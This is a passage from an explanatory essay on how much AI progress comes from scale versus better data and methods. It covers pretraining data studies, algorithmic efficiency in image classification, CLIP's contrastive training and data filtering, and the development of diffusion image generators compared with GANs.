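Gundlach and colleagues left data quality out of their total, so their figures can't show how much progress came from better text. Patel and Han tested this directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public training recipe and one public dataset. They trained small models using different combinations of recipe and dataset, with budgets of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Losses on different datasets aren't comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

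At the largest budget, the newest data gave a 12.0× gain over the oldest, and the newest recipe gave a 3.7× gain. Patel and Han consider the two gains mostly independent, because the sum of separate data and recipe effects explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But their figures suggest some overlap. If the gains multiplied, the newest data and recipe together would give about 44×. The measured joint gain was 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. In the experiments with transformer components, the combined gain was also smaller than the product of the separate gains.

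This is good evidence that better data can replace some compute in small models, though data quality may matter less in large ones. Patel and Han point out that a small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, whereas a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Their test may also undervalue better training recipes, because many improvements are meant to keep very large runs from failing and can be essential at that scale even if they don't help in a small test.

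AI capabilities improved over the year before Ho's post without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent gains do.

### Image classification with less compute

Image classification gives a clearer case of progress without larger training runs. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) calculated how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the deep learning boom. Matching it meant including the correct label among five guesses for 79.1% of test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. By 2019, EfficientNet-b0 could do this with 1/44 of AlexNet's training compute, using 1/22 as many passes through the training images and half the compute per pass. Moore's law would have given an improvement of about 11× over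 those seven years.

The exact gain depends on how the test is run. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and stopping there would have reduced the gain to 30×. Lowering the learning rate smoothly instead of in steps often made the newer networks look two to four times more efficient, with no meaningful effect on their final accuracy. Hernandez and Brown also attribute part of the progress to architecture search, in which a program tries many network designs, but they count only the compute used to train the finished network. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), a statistical study, estimated that efficiency doubled about every nine months instead of every 16.

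The target stayed at the 2012 level, so the compute needed to reach it fell as methods improved. This contradicts the catch-up claim, that reproducing a capability requires the original scale, but not the frontier claim, since matching AlexNet in 2019 was no longer an advance in what AI could do. Hernandez and Brown think that new capabilities probably make up a larger part of progress than these reductions in compute. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, a post about their results, describes a pattern in some kinds of research where a new capability typically takes a lot of compute at first, and better methods then greatly reduce the amount needed.

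### Changing the exponent

*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) reports newer methods whose gains also grow with compute, so the transformer may not be the only invention that scales unusually well. The most successful of these methods makes a transformer deeper during training. At first, each token passes through two copies of a middle block of layers. Between halfway and four-fifths of the way through training, the program duplicates the trained copies to make four, which then continue to learn separately. The idea is that networks learn simple patterns first, so the extra layers would waste compute early on.

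A standard transformer needed 1.30 times as much compute as the growing model to reach the same loss at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and 1.55 times as much at 10²⁰ FLOP. Making a standard transformer deeper from the start gave a gain that stayed near 1.08×. To check the trend, the team trained a growing model with 7.4 billion parameters, using eight times the largest budget in their fits. Its loss was slightly lower than predicted, and its estimated gain was 1.8×. The gain rises by roughly a tenth for every tenfold increase in compute, and the team projects 2.7× at 10²⁵ FLOP, almost four orders of magnitude beyond the largest run. This is a modest change compared with the move from LSTMs to transformers.

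The paper also reports that this model matched the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on a set of benchmarks with about 1/20 of the compute. Chen and colleagues call the comparison only indicative, because the training data differed and GPT-3's score came from a separate estimate. On the same benchmarks, they estimate the growing model's advantage over their own standard transformer at about 2.5× to 3.5×, so much of the 20-fold difference must have other causes, such as better data.

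Their work also shows that tuning can distort a comparison of slopes. Another of their changes normalises the signal between blocks of layers and adds back the output of the earliest block. This improved the exponent when they tuned the new design separately, but not when they reused the standard transformer's settings. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each type of network but took most of the other LSTM settings from a 2017 study, so some of the difference they found between LSTMs and transformers could be due to tuning.

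Methods that improve with scale also matter for the discovery claim, that only those who work at large scale find new methods. Gundlach and colleagues warn that such a method may look unimpressive or even harmful in a small experiment, so researchers with little compute could reject it. But neither team needed a huge budget to detect a difference in slope. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight Nvidia V100 graphics processors, a 2017 model. Chen and colleagues did most of their runs on a single machine with eight newer processors. A small team can evidently find a method that scales better, even if only a large developer can get most of the benefit.

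## Contrastive image-text models

OpenAI's CLIP scaled up a method that small projects had tried first. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) describes CLIP as a simplified version of ConVIRT, which learned from medical images and their accompanying text. ConVIRT and two similar systems used days of processor time to train on 100,000 to 200,000 images, while CLIP trained on 400 million.

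Most image classifiers of the time learned from photographs that people had sorted into a fixed list of categories, such as the 1,000 in ImageNet. Adding a category meant labelling more photographs. Captions already exist on the web in huge numbers and can describe almost anything, so a model that learns from them isn't limited to a fixed list.

### How CLIP learns

CLIP has two networks, called encoders. One turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other turns a caption into a vector with the same number of entries. CLIP rescales every vector to length 1, then compares an image with a caption by multiplying their vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The sum is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

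Each training step uses a batch of N image-caption pairs. The program compares every image with every caption, which gives a matrix of N × N similarities with the correct pairs on the diagonal. Training raises the N similarities on the diagonal and lowers the other N² − N by minimising the contrastive loss:

L = −(1/2N) × Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ) ) ]

Here sᵢⱼ is the similarity of image i and caption j divided by the temperature, τ. The first logarithm measures how well the model picks the right caption for image i, and the second measures how well it picks the right image for caption i. A low temperature enlarges the differences between similarities. CLIP starts with a temperature of 0.07 and adjusts it during training.

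Suppose a batch has three pairs, the temperature is 0.1 and the encoders give these similarities:

| | "a dog" | "a car" | "a cake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image of a dog | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Image of a car | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Image of a cake | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

For the dog image, dividing by 0.1 gives 3, 1 and 2. Their exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 7.4, which add up to 30.2, so the right caption gets a probability of 20.1/30.2, or about 67%. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, 0.41. The car and cake images have penalties of 0.07 and 0.41, so the average for the three images is 0.29. Doing the same down the columns gives penalties of 0.35, 0.09 and 0.41 for the captions, with an average of 0.28. The loss is the average of these two averages, about 0.29. Random guessing would give log 3, or 1.10. Most of the loss comes from confusing the dog with the cake, so the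 next adjustment will mainly push those two apart.

CLIP trained on batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs. For each image, it had to pick the right one of the batch's captions, and random guessing would have given a loss of 10.4.

The same comparison makes CLIP a zero-shot classifier. A user writes one caption for each category, such as "A photo of a dog.", and CLIP chooses the caption most similar to the image. Changing the categories only requires changing the text. Using captions like this instead of bare category names raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points, and combining 80 different phrases added another 3.5. Across 36 datasets, better wording improved accuracy by almost five points on average, about as much as training with four times the compute.

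### Method and scale in CLIP's results

Radford and colleagues chose the contrastive loss because it was efficient. They had first trained a model to write out each image's caption. That model learned to recognise ImageNet categories three times more slowly than a simpler one that predicted which words the caption contained, regardless of order. Giving the simpler model a contrastive loss made learning another four times faster. Together these results suggest that the contrastive model learned roughly 12 times faster than the one that wrote captions, but the comparison used a fairly small image encoder, so the advantage might differ at larger scales. The type of image encoder also affected efficiency. Vision transformers needed about a third as much compute as ResNets, an older kind of network.

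The scale was also new for this kind of training. The team used 500,000 queries to search for image-text pairs and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. They trained eight models that spanned almost two orders of magnitude in compute. Each model processed 12.8 billion images during training, counting repeats. The largest ResNet ran for 18 days on 592 V100 graphics processors (GPUs), or about 10,700 GPU-days. The largest vision transformer took about 3,100 GPU-days and performed better.

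CLIP's parameter count was much less remarkable. The released vision-transformer versions have between 150 million and 428 million parameters, as listed in *Page image classifier fine-tuned on century-spanning archives of scanned documents* (2026). GPT-3 has about 400 times as many as the largest of these.

The best CLIP model classified 76.2% of ImageNet images correctly without using any of ImageNet's labelled training examples, matching the original ResNet-50, which had learned from 1.28 million of them. An earlier zero-shot system, Visual N-Grams, had reached only 11.5% in 2017, but CLIP had ten times as much data and probably over a thousand times as much training compute. For a closer comparison, Radford and colleagues trained a small CLIP model on the older system's dataset, and it matched the 11.5% within a day on one GPU. Newer methods could therefore reach the old result with little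 compute, but we don't know how much of the remaining 65 points they could have delivered without the extra scale.

Within the CLIP family, the average error fell smoothly as compute rose 44-fold. The team fitted simple classifiers to the models' image vectors to compare them with other models. On a standard set of 12 tasks, small CLIP models did worse than ResNets trained on a larger version of ImageNet, but the largest CLIP model slightly outperformed the best existing model. On a broader set of 27 tasks, CLIP models of every size used compute more efficiently than their competitors.

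CLIP also failed at some very easy tasks. It recognised only 88% of the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset, fewer than logistic regression, one of the simplest statistical methods, applied directly to the pixels. Radford and colleagues found almost no similar images in CLIP's training data. CLIP was also weak at counting objects, and close to random at judging the distance to the nearest car. The team estimated that zero-shot CLIP would need about 1,000 times more compute to match the best existing systems overall, which they called infeasible with the hardware of 2021. They recommended research into efficiency. The estimate assumes that the method and data remain the same, and later studies changed both.

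### Scaling laws that depend on the dataset

OpenAI kept CLIP's training data private. Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, trained similar models on public data from LAION, an organisation that collects image-text pairs from the web. They varied the size of the model, the number of different pairs (80 million, 400 million or 2 billion) and the number of examples seen in training, counting repeats (3 billion, 13 billion or 34 billion). For each task, they fitted the error as a power law in training compute and compared the exponent with that of OpenAI's own models. The exponents imply very different costs for halving the error:

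| Task | LAION data: exponent | Compute to halve the error | OpenAI data: exponent | Compute to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification | −0.11 | about 550× | −0.16 | about 80× |
| Altered versions of ImageNet | −0.13 | about 210× | −0.24 | about 18× |
| Image retrieval, COCO | −0.08 | about 5,800× | −0.05 | about 1,000,000× |
| Image retrieval, Flickr30K | −0.19 | about 38× | −0.10 | about 1,000× |

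OpenAI's models improve faster at classification, and the LAION models improve faster at retrieval (finding the image that fits a caption). The two families share the same designs and nearly the same training procedure. The main difference was batch size, which changed results by no more than half a point in control experiments. Cherti and colleagues therefore suspect, but did not test, that the training data explain the difference. LAION had used one of OpenAI's CLIP models to select well-matched pairs, which may suit retrieval, while OpenAI's collection may resemble ImageNet more closely. The OpenAI exponents were also estimated from only three models. But if the explanation is right, better data can give a gain that grows with compute, as the transformer did over the LSTM.

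Scaling one quantity alone often didn't improve results. Smaller models did no better with 2 billion pairs than with 400 million until they trained on 34 billion examples. Adding parameters can also fail to help. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) reports results for MetaCLIP, a later variant of CLIP, with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. Each model processed 2 billion images during training. The average score on questions about images stayed between 52.3 and 53.2, and the largest model did slightly worse than the one with 3 billion parameters.

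Cherti and colleagues used their fitted curve to predict that one of their largest designs would reach 79.1% on ImageNet after 34 billion examples. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) includes a table showing that it reached 78.5%, which is close to the prediction. But the same table includes a smaller model that reached 79.2% with a ninth of the compute, because it was trained on better data.

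### Better data for the same model

DataComp is a competition in which the organisers fix the model, the training code and the compute, and contestants choose only the data. They can filter a pool of up to 12.8 billion image-text pairs from the web. The organisers' best filter kept a pair only if its image resembled images in ImageNet and an OpenAI CLIP model ranked the pair among the best-matched 30%. This left about 1.4 billion pairs. A model trained on them scored 79.2% on ImageNet, compared with 75.5% for OpenAI's model with the same design and training compute.

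Gadre and colleagues repeated the experiment at four scales. The pool grew tenfold at each step, while the two smallest scales shared one model and the two largest used progressively bigger ones:

| Training compute, relative to the smallest run | Unfiltered data | Best filter at the largest scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 17.6% | 29.7% |
| 270 | 45.9% | 63.1% |
| 11,600 | 72.3% | 79.2% |

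Filtering helped at every scale, but it couldn't make up for a large gap in compute. The filtered run in the third row scored well below the unfiltered run in the fourth, which used a larger model and about 42 times as much compute.

The ImageNet score overstates the filter's benefit, because the filter selected images that resembled ImageNet. At the largest scale, accuracy improved by 6.9 points on ImageNet but by 4.2 points averaged over 38 tasks. The filter also relied on a CLIP model that had taken as much compute to train as the new one. Including that training roughly doubles the total compute, not counting the compute needed to run the CLIP model over the whole pool, though the total would remain well below that of the larger LAION model. Some of the benefit doesn't require a CLIP model. In the third row's setting, keeping only English captions that mention an ImageNet category raised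 accuracy from 45.9% to 56.1%.

Developers can improve the training procedure as well. *Improved baselines for vision-language pre-training* (2023) reports that a new procedure added 7.4 to 9.5 points on ImageNet at three model sizes, with only 15 million pairs. In *An Inverse Scaling Law for CLIP Training* (2023), changes to the procedure added only 1.8 points, while a larger model added 3.5.

### How many examples a concept needs

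Even in a zero-shot test, CLIP's training data may include thousands of captioned pictures of the objects involved. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters. They compiled 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets, counted how often each appeared in both an image and its caption in the training data, and compared the counts with the models' performance.

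In the ten CLIP models examined, accuracy on a concept rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of training images showing it, so each tenfold increase in images added about the same number of percentage points. If going from 100 to 1,000 pictures of a bird species adds ten points, the next ten points take 9,000 more pictures. Over two-thirds of the concepts hardly occurred in the training data, which puts them at the low-accuracy end of this line.

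Common concepts are more likely to have near-copies of the test images in the training data, which could have produced the trend. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million images most similar to the test images from a dataset of 200 million, and the trend remained. It also held for models trained on 30 million artificial image-text pairs. These checks don't completely isolate the effect of frequency, because the study compares different concepts, and rare ones, such as particular snakes and birds, may also be harder to tell apart.

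The team then built a test of 290 rare concepts, including eggnog and the wormsnake. All 40 CLIP models they tried did worse on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points, although the gap was narrower for larger models.

If a developer collects data at random, getting ten times as many pictures of a rare object means collecting ten times as many pictures of everything. A developer who knows which object is missing can search for it instead, and needs only a few thousand extra images. Scale is therefore most useful for tasks that nobody anticipated. A test of general capability is supposed to include such tasks, so this is one of the stronger arguments that broad ability requires scale.

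### A hundred billion pairs, and small models

Since 2025, research has moved towards both far larger datasets and models that fit on a phone. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) reviews several successors to CLIP, including SigLIP, and many of the newer models are versions of SigLIP. SigLIP is easier to scale because it classifies each image-caption pair separately as matching or not, instead of choosing among all the captions in a batch.

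*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) trained SigLIP models on 1 billion, 10 billion or 100 billion different image-text pairs. Every model saw 100 billion examples in total, repeating the smaller datasets, so compute was the same for each dataset size. The largest model's ImageNet error fell from 29.6% to 25.6% with the first tenfold increase in data, but only to 24.9% with the second. Across the standard tests, the second increase made no statistically significant difference.

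More data clearly helped with less common material. In one test, models had to identify where in the world a photo of a household object was taken, after seeing ten examples from each place. Their error fell from 64.6% to 59.1% and then to 53.7% as the dataset grew. Results also improved for languages that are rare online, such as Telugu, as we would expect from the trend Udandarao and colleagues found. A random sample ten times larger contains about ten times as many examples of whatever is rare. Wang and colleagues also found that filtering data with CLIP removes some of this cultural variety, so DataComp's best filter may have a drawback that can't be measured with ImageNet.

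On ImageNet, the model trained on a hundred billion pairs scored 75.1%, while DataComp's smaller model scored 79.2% after training on about an eighth as many examples. The two aren't strictly comparable, because Wang and colleagues used captions in many languages and skipped half of the image data to save compute. Still, the result suggests that a developer who cares mainly about a known benchmark should focus on choosing data.

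Longer training also still helps. *Perception Encoder* (2025) describes a training procedure that performs much better than the original CLIP's. With this procedure, a model the same size as the largest original CLIP was still gaining accuracy almost linearly on most datasets after 24 billion examples.

*MobileCLIP2* (Faghri, Vasu and colleagues, 2025) describes models that Apple built for mobile devices. One of them matches a prominent SigLIP model on ImageNet but has half as many parameters. An earlier model in the series performed about as well on average as one of OpenAI's CLIP models and was a third of its size.

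Distillation accounts for much of this. The small model learns to reproduce the similarities that two larger CLIP models, the teachers, calculate between images and captions. Another model writes additional captions. In a short test on 12 million pairs, adding the teachers and extra captions raised ImageNet accuracy from 49.9% to 63.0%. The later captioning model had been trained on 13 billion examples, about 50 times as many as the small model processed in that test. Faghri and colleagues also trained small models on 13 billion examples, slightly more than OpenAI had used for CLIP. These models have few parameters and need little compute to run, but they still depended on training at a very large scale.

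### What CLIP implies for the four claims

DataComp contradicts the claim that any advance requires scaling, since better data improved on OpenAI's result with the same model and compute. The best dataset was larger than OpenAI's, with 1.4 billion pairs to 400 million, but Gadre and colleagues also beat OpenAI's model by training on a subset of 400 million pairs. Having a far larger pool to choose from helped, but they didn't need to train on more pairs than OpenAI did.

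The same experiments count against the catch-up claim. MobileCLIP2 is weaker evidence against it, because its small models learned from larger ones.

The history of the method also weakens the discovery claim. Radford and colleagues trace CLIP's loss to a 2016 paper on a different problem, and ConVIRT had already applied it to images and text at small scale. Research on data can also take little compute. A run at DataComp's smallest scale takes four hours on one A100 GPU, and the ranking of filters at that scale is a reasonable guide to their ranking at larger scales, but a team limited to those runs would have chosen a different filter from the one that won at the largest scale. But CLIP's zero-shot accuracy was also a discovery of a kind, and nobody had shown anything close to it before OpenAI trained at scale.

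CLIP gives the frontier claim some support, mostly as a claim about data and compute. Its breadth came from training on hundreds of millions of varied captions, and so far no one has shown how to get that breadth from a small collection without help from a larger model. By 2022, three systems from other teams had reached 85% to 86% on ImageNet zero-shot, using larger encoders and much more data. But they also used labelled images whose categories overlapped almost completely with ImageNet's, so their accuracy can't be attributed to scale alone.

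Even the best of these results concern a fairly narrow ability, because CLIP can choose among supplied captions but can't write an answer. Its wider influence comes partly from other systems that use its encoders, including image generators and language-model assistants. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) still compares CLIP variants for use in these assistants.

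## Diffusion image generators

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, date from 2015. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) gave what they believed was the first demonstration that these models could produce high-quality images. By 2022, diffusion was the basis of Stable Diffusion and Imagen, which can generate images of a wide range of subjects from text descriptions. The method has also spread to video, protein design and weather forecasting (Turner, Diaconu and colleagues, 2024, *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models in Six Simple Steps*). Better methods and larger models and datasets both contributed to this progress, and side-by-side comparisons in the original papers make it possible to separate much of their effects.

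### Adding and removing noise

To train a diffusion model, researchers take real images and gradually destroy them. Each step shrinks every pixel value slightly and adds some noise:

x_t = √(1 − β_t) × x_{t−1} + √β_t × ε

Here x_t is the pixel's value after step t, ε is a random number drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and β_t sets how much noise the step adds. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps and raised β_t in equal increments from 0.0001 to 0.02.

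A fairly bright pixel might have a value of 204 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The program rescales pixel values to lie between −1 and 1, so 204 becomes 0.6. If the random number at the first step is −0.5, the new value is 0.99995 × 0.6 + 0.01 × (−0.5) = 0.595, or about 203 on the original scale. Nobody would notice the change, but after 1,000 steps almost nothing of the image remains.

The program doesn't have to carry out the steps one by one, because a single formula gives the result of any number of them:

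x_t = √ᾱ_t × x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) × ε

In this formula x₀ is the original value and ᾱ_t is the product of (1 − β) over the first t steps. With Ho and colleagues' schedule, the two multipliers change as follows:

| Step | Multiplier on the original image | Multiplier on the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99995 | 0.01 |
| 250 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 500 | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 1.00 |

For each training example, the program picks an image, a step and some noise at random. The network receives the noisy image and the step number and has to predict the noise. The loss is the average squared error:

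L = average of ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

where ε_θ is the network's prediction. Suppose the program takes the same pixel to step 250 with ε = −0.5. Its noisy value is 0.724 × 0.6 − 0.690 × 0.5 = 0.089. If the network predicts −0.4, the squared error is 0.01, and the prediction implies an original value of about 0.50 instead of 0.6.

From a very noisy image, the network can recover only large-scale features, so generation also proceeds in small steps. It starts with pure noise at step 1,000 and repeatedly applies

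x_{t−1} = [x_t − β_t/√(1 − ᾱ_t) × ε_θ(x_t, t)] / √(1 − β_t) + σ_t × z

The part in brackets subtracts a small fraction of the predicted noise. The last term adds a little fresh noise, where z is drawn from the same bell curve as ε and σ_t sets the noise's size. For the example pixel, the subtraction moves the value from 0.089 to 0.093, and the fresh noise has a standard deviation of about 0.07. Later steps must remove this noise, so the final step adds none. Large features of the image appear before details.

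Ho and colleagues' first results took very little compute. Their model for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, had 35.7 million parameters and trained in 10.6 hours on hardware similar to eight V100 GPUs. That is about 3.5 GPU-days, and the largest CLIP vision transformer took nearly 900 times as many. The model scored 3.17 on Fréchet inception distance (FID), which passes real and generated images through an image classifier and compares the statistics of the results. Lower scores are better, and the best earlier generator that worked without category labels had scored 3.26.

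Much of this result came from simplifying the loss. The theory behind the method weights each noise level differently. When Ho and colleagues dropped these weights, training emphasized the noisier, harder cases more, and the same network's FID fell from 13.51 to 3.17.

Increasing the model from 114 million to about 256 million parameters also helped, lowering the FID on pictures of bedrooms from 6.36 to 4.90. The larger model trained for about half as many steps, so the two runs used roughly the same compute if compute per step grows in proportion to parameters. StyleGAN, an established generator of another type, still did better, scoring 2.65 on the same task.

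This history weakens the claim that only those who work at large scale discover new methods. All three authors were at the University of California, Berkeley, and they used only a few processors, which Google provided.

### Overtaking adversarial generators

StyleGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN has a generator, which turns random numbers into an image in a single pass, and a discriminator, which learns to tell generated images from real ones. The two networks train against each other. In 2020, GANs had the best scores on most image-generation tests.

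*Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) closed the gap with two changes. The first was to improve the network, mainly by using attention at more image resolutions and borrowing a component from BigGAN, a leading GAN. This lowered the FID on 128×128 ImageNet images from 13.21 to 10.21 after the same number of training steps. Making the network deeper also helped, but Dhariwal and Nichol rejected this because it slowed training too much.

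Their other change was classifier guidance. They trained a classifier to recognise the category of a noisy image, then used it during generation to push each step towards the category they wanted. Guidance lowered the FID for 256×256 images from 10.94 to 4.59 and added only about 5% to the training compute. It also reduced variety. Recall, which measures how much of the range of real images a generator covers, fell from 0.63 to 0.52.

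Dhariwal and Nichol then compared their models with GANs at similar training budgets, measured in days on one V100 GPU:

| Images | GAN | GAN compute | GAN FID | Diffusion compute | Diffusion FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horses | StyleGAN2 | 130 | 3.84 | 116 | 2.57 |
| Cats | StyleGAN2 | 115 | 7.25 | 92 | 5.57 |
| ImageNet, 128×128 | BigGAN-deep | 64–128 | 6.02 | 63 | 5.67 |
| ImageNet, 256×256 | BigGAN-deep | 128–256 | 6.95 | 126 | 4.93 |
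| ImageNet, 512×512 | BigGAN-deep | 256–512 | 8.43 | 198 | 7.59 |

The diffusion model did better in every comparison without using more compute, so the method itself was better by this measure. The compute budgets for BigGAN-deep are rough conversions from another type of processor, but even the low end of each range is close to or above the diffusion model's budget.

The paper's best-known scores took far more compute. At 128×128, raising compute from 63 to 530 GPU-days lowered the FID from 5.67 to 3.09. Returns diminished as training continued. Doubling it from 500,000 steps to a million cut the FID by 23%, and doubling it again cut the FID by a further 17%. Another GAN, LOGAN, had already reached 3.36, so the lead over the best GAN at this resolution was small and depended on the extra compute.

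Diffusion also shifts some computation from training to use. A GAN needs one pass through its network per image, while the guided diffusion model needed 25 to match or beat BigGAN-deep. On 256×256 images, increasing the number of passes from 25 to 250 improved its FID from 5.44 to 4.59. Comparisons of training compute leave out these extra passes, which add up in a heavily used generator because they are repeated for every image.

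### Latent diffusion

These models still needed more compute than most researchers had. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) reports that generating the 50,000 images researchers typically use to calculate an FID took about five days on one A100 GPU, or nearly nine seconds per image.

Most of the information in a digital image describes detail that people can't see, and an ordinary diffusion model has to process all of it at every step. Rombach and colleagues removed this detail beforehand with an autoencoder, a pair of networks. The encoder compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers, and the decoder reconstructs the image from that grid. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of eight, a 256×256 image becomes a 32×32 grid, with 1/64 as many positions. The diffusion model learns to generate only these compressed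 grids, known as latents, and the decoder turns each finished one into a full-size image in a single pass. Researchers can reuse one autoencoder for many diffusion models.

To find the best amount of compression, the team trained models with the same number of parameters for the same number of steps, each on one A100. After two million steps, the model with eightfold compression had an FID 38 points lower than the model working directly on pixels. Compressing by a factor of 32 lost too much detail, and factors between 4 and 16 worked best. The pixel model was learning slowly and might have narrowed the gap with much longer training, but that would have taken more compute.

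The saving is clearer in a test on inpainting, or filling in a missing part of an image, where working on latents cut the time for one pass through the data from 20.7 hours to 7.0. After six passes, the latent model had a better FID, 15.0 compared with 24.7.

On ImageNet, a latent model with 400 million parameters reached an FID of 3.60, while Dhariwal and Nichol's guided model, with 608 million, reached 4.59. Without guidance, the scores were almost the same, at 10.56 and 10.94. Compression therefore mainly reduced the compute diffusion needed, and most of the improvement in quality came from guidance. On images of bedrooms, the latent model scored worse than Dhariwal and Nichol's, at 2.95 against 1.90, but it had half the parameters and needed a quarter of the training resources.

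Rombach and colleagues used a newer form of guidance that needs no classifier. During training, the program occasionally hides the label or caption, so the network learns to predict noise both with and without it. During generation, the program combines the two predictions:

ε̃ = w × ε(with caption) + (1 − w) × ε(without caption)

If the predictions for a pixel are 0.5 with the caption and 0.4 without it, and w is 3, the combined prediction is 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.7. The formula multiplies the difference the caption makes by w. Using it lowered the FID of the team's text-to-image model from 23.31 to 12.63 without changing the model's size.

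That model had 1.45 billion parameters. OpenAI's GLIDE, a diffusion model with 6 billion, scored 12.24 on the same test, which uses captions from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. Rombach and colleagues nearly matched GLIDE with about a quarter of the parameters, which is evidence against the catch-up claim as it applies to model size. They still needed a lot of data, and trained on 400 million image-text pairs from LAION. Their method led to Stable Diffusion, which was also a foundation model, so image generation still depended on broad data even with more efficient training.

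### Imagen and the value of a larger text encoder

Google's Imagen was much larger, with about 7.6 billion parameters in four networks. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022) describes a text encoder with 4.6 billion parameters that turned the user's description into vectors. A diffusion model with 2 billion parameters then generated a 64×64 image, and two smaller diffusion models enlarged it to 1024×1024.

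Saharia and colleagues varied the sizes of the text encoder and the main image network. Enlarging either improved the images, but a larger text encoder did much more to improve image quality and the match between images and their descriptions. That encoder was T5-XXL, a language model that Google had trained on text alone. They kept its parameters fixed, so they could process all the captions in advance, adding negligible computation to the rest of the training.

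They also tried CLIP's text encoder, which had been trained on captions. On COCO the two encoders performed about equally. On DrawBench, a set of 200 harder prompts that the team wrote or collected, human raters preferred the images made with T5-XXL in all 11 categories, including numbers of objects, spatial relations and rare words. COCO's captions were too simple to show the benefit of the larger language model.

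This result complicates the claim that image generation advanced independently of large general models, because Imagen's most valuable component, T5-XXL, was such a model. Imagen's own training compute excludes what Google used to train T5-XXL, just as a distilled model's training compute excludes its teacher's. But the experiment gives little evidence that image networks themselves have to keep growing.

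Imagen scored 7.27 on COCO, where lower is better, ahead of 10.39 for OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and 12.24 for GLIDE. Part of the lead came from new techniques. Strong guidance can push predicted pixel values outside the allowed range and spoil the image, and a new way of rescaling them made images clearly more realistic. A redesigned network also let the models that enlarge the images train two to three times faster. The rest of the lead is harder to attribute, because Imagen also had about 860 million image-text pairs, more than the latent diffusion model. Its main image network processed 5.1 billion examples, about six times the size of the dataset. Saharia and colleagues did not find overfitting to be a problem and thought longer training might help further.

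FID is an imperfect guide to quality, so the team also showed people a generated image and a real photograph and asked which looked more realistic. Participants chose Imagen's image about 39% of the time; 50% would have meant they couldn't tell the difference. Imagen drew people less well, and the figure rose to about 44% for scenes without them.

In the same year, Google also developed Parti, an autoregressive transformer that produces an image piece by piece, much as a language model writes text. Its developers scaled it from 350 million to 20 billion parameters, and its images were hard to tell apart from Imagen's, so diffusion was not the only way to produce such images. The largest Parti model had more than twice as many parameters as all of Imagen's networks combined. This fits the view that diffusion reduced the scale required, but comparing two systems with different data and training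 can't establish this.

Size alone didn't guarantee good results for autoregressive models either. Rombach and colleagues list two with 4 billion parameters each. CogView scored 27.10 on COCO and Make-A-Scene scored 11.84. Make-A-Scene used guidance, which probably explains some of the difference.

### Did GANs lose because nobody scaled them?

Branwen, who wrote the essay on the scaling hypothesis, argues in *GANs Didn’t Fail, They Were Abandoned* that diffusion didn't beat GANs on merit. DeepMind's BigGAN impressed researchers in 2018, but no larger GAN followed, while developers trained other kinds of generator on billions of images. In his account, the few people interested in scaling GANs moved on to other work or ran into minor obstacles, and those who later had the resources preferred other methods.

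The usual explanation is that GANs are unstable. The generator and discriminator are trained against each other, so training has to find a balance between them and can collapse. The essay quotes the researcher Tom Goldstein, who points out that GANs appeared in 2014 but stable ways to train them on ImageNet took another three years. Rombach and colleagues also objected that GANs' good results were mostly confined to data with limited variety.

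Branwen replies that instability is a problem of small models and small datasets. When DeepMind trained a larger BigGAN on JFT-300M, a collection about 300 times the size of ImageNet, training stayed stable without special adjustments. Tensorfork, a volunteer group that included Branwen, trained BigGAN and StyleGAN2 on about 110 million mixed images, and neither collapsed. He also notes that nobody had measured a scaling law for any GAN, so there was no evidence that GANs scale worse.

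These runs are good evidence that large GANs can train stably, but weaker evidence that they would have produced good images. Tensorfork's StyleGAN2 produced mostly "suggestive blobs", and its BigGAN images were still poor, partly because of a programming error and an unfinished run. The essay says that few studies compare the methods' compute at equal quality. Dhariwal and Nichol's comparison comes close to doing this, and diffusion does better on every dataset. But the comparison stops at ImageNet, so it can't show which method would have won with hundreds of times more data.

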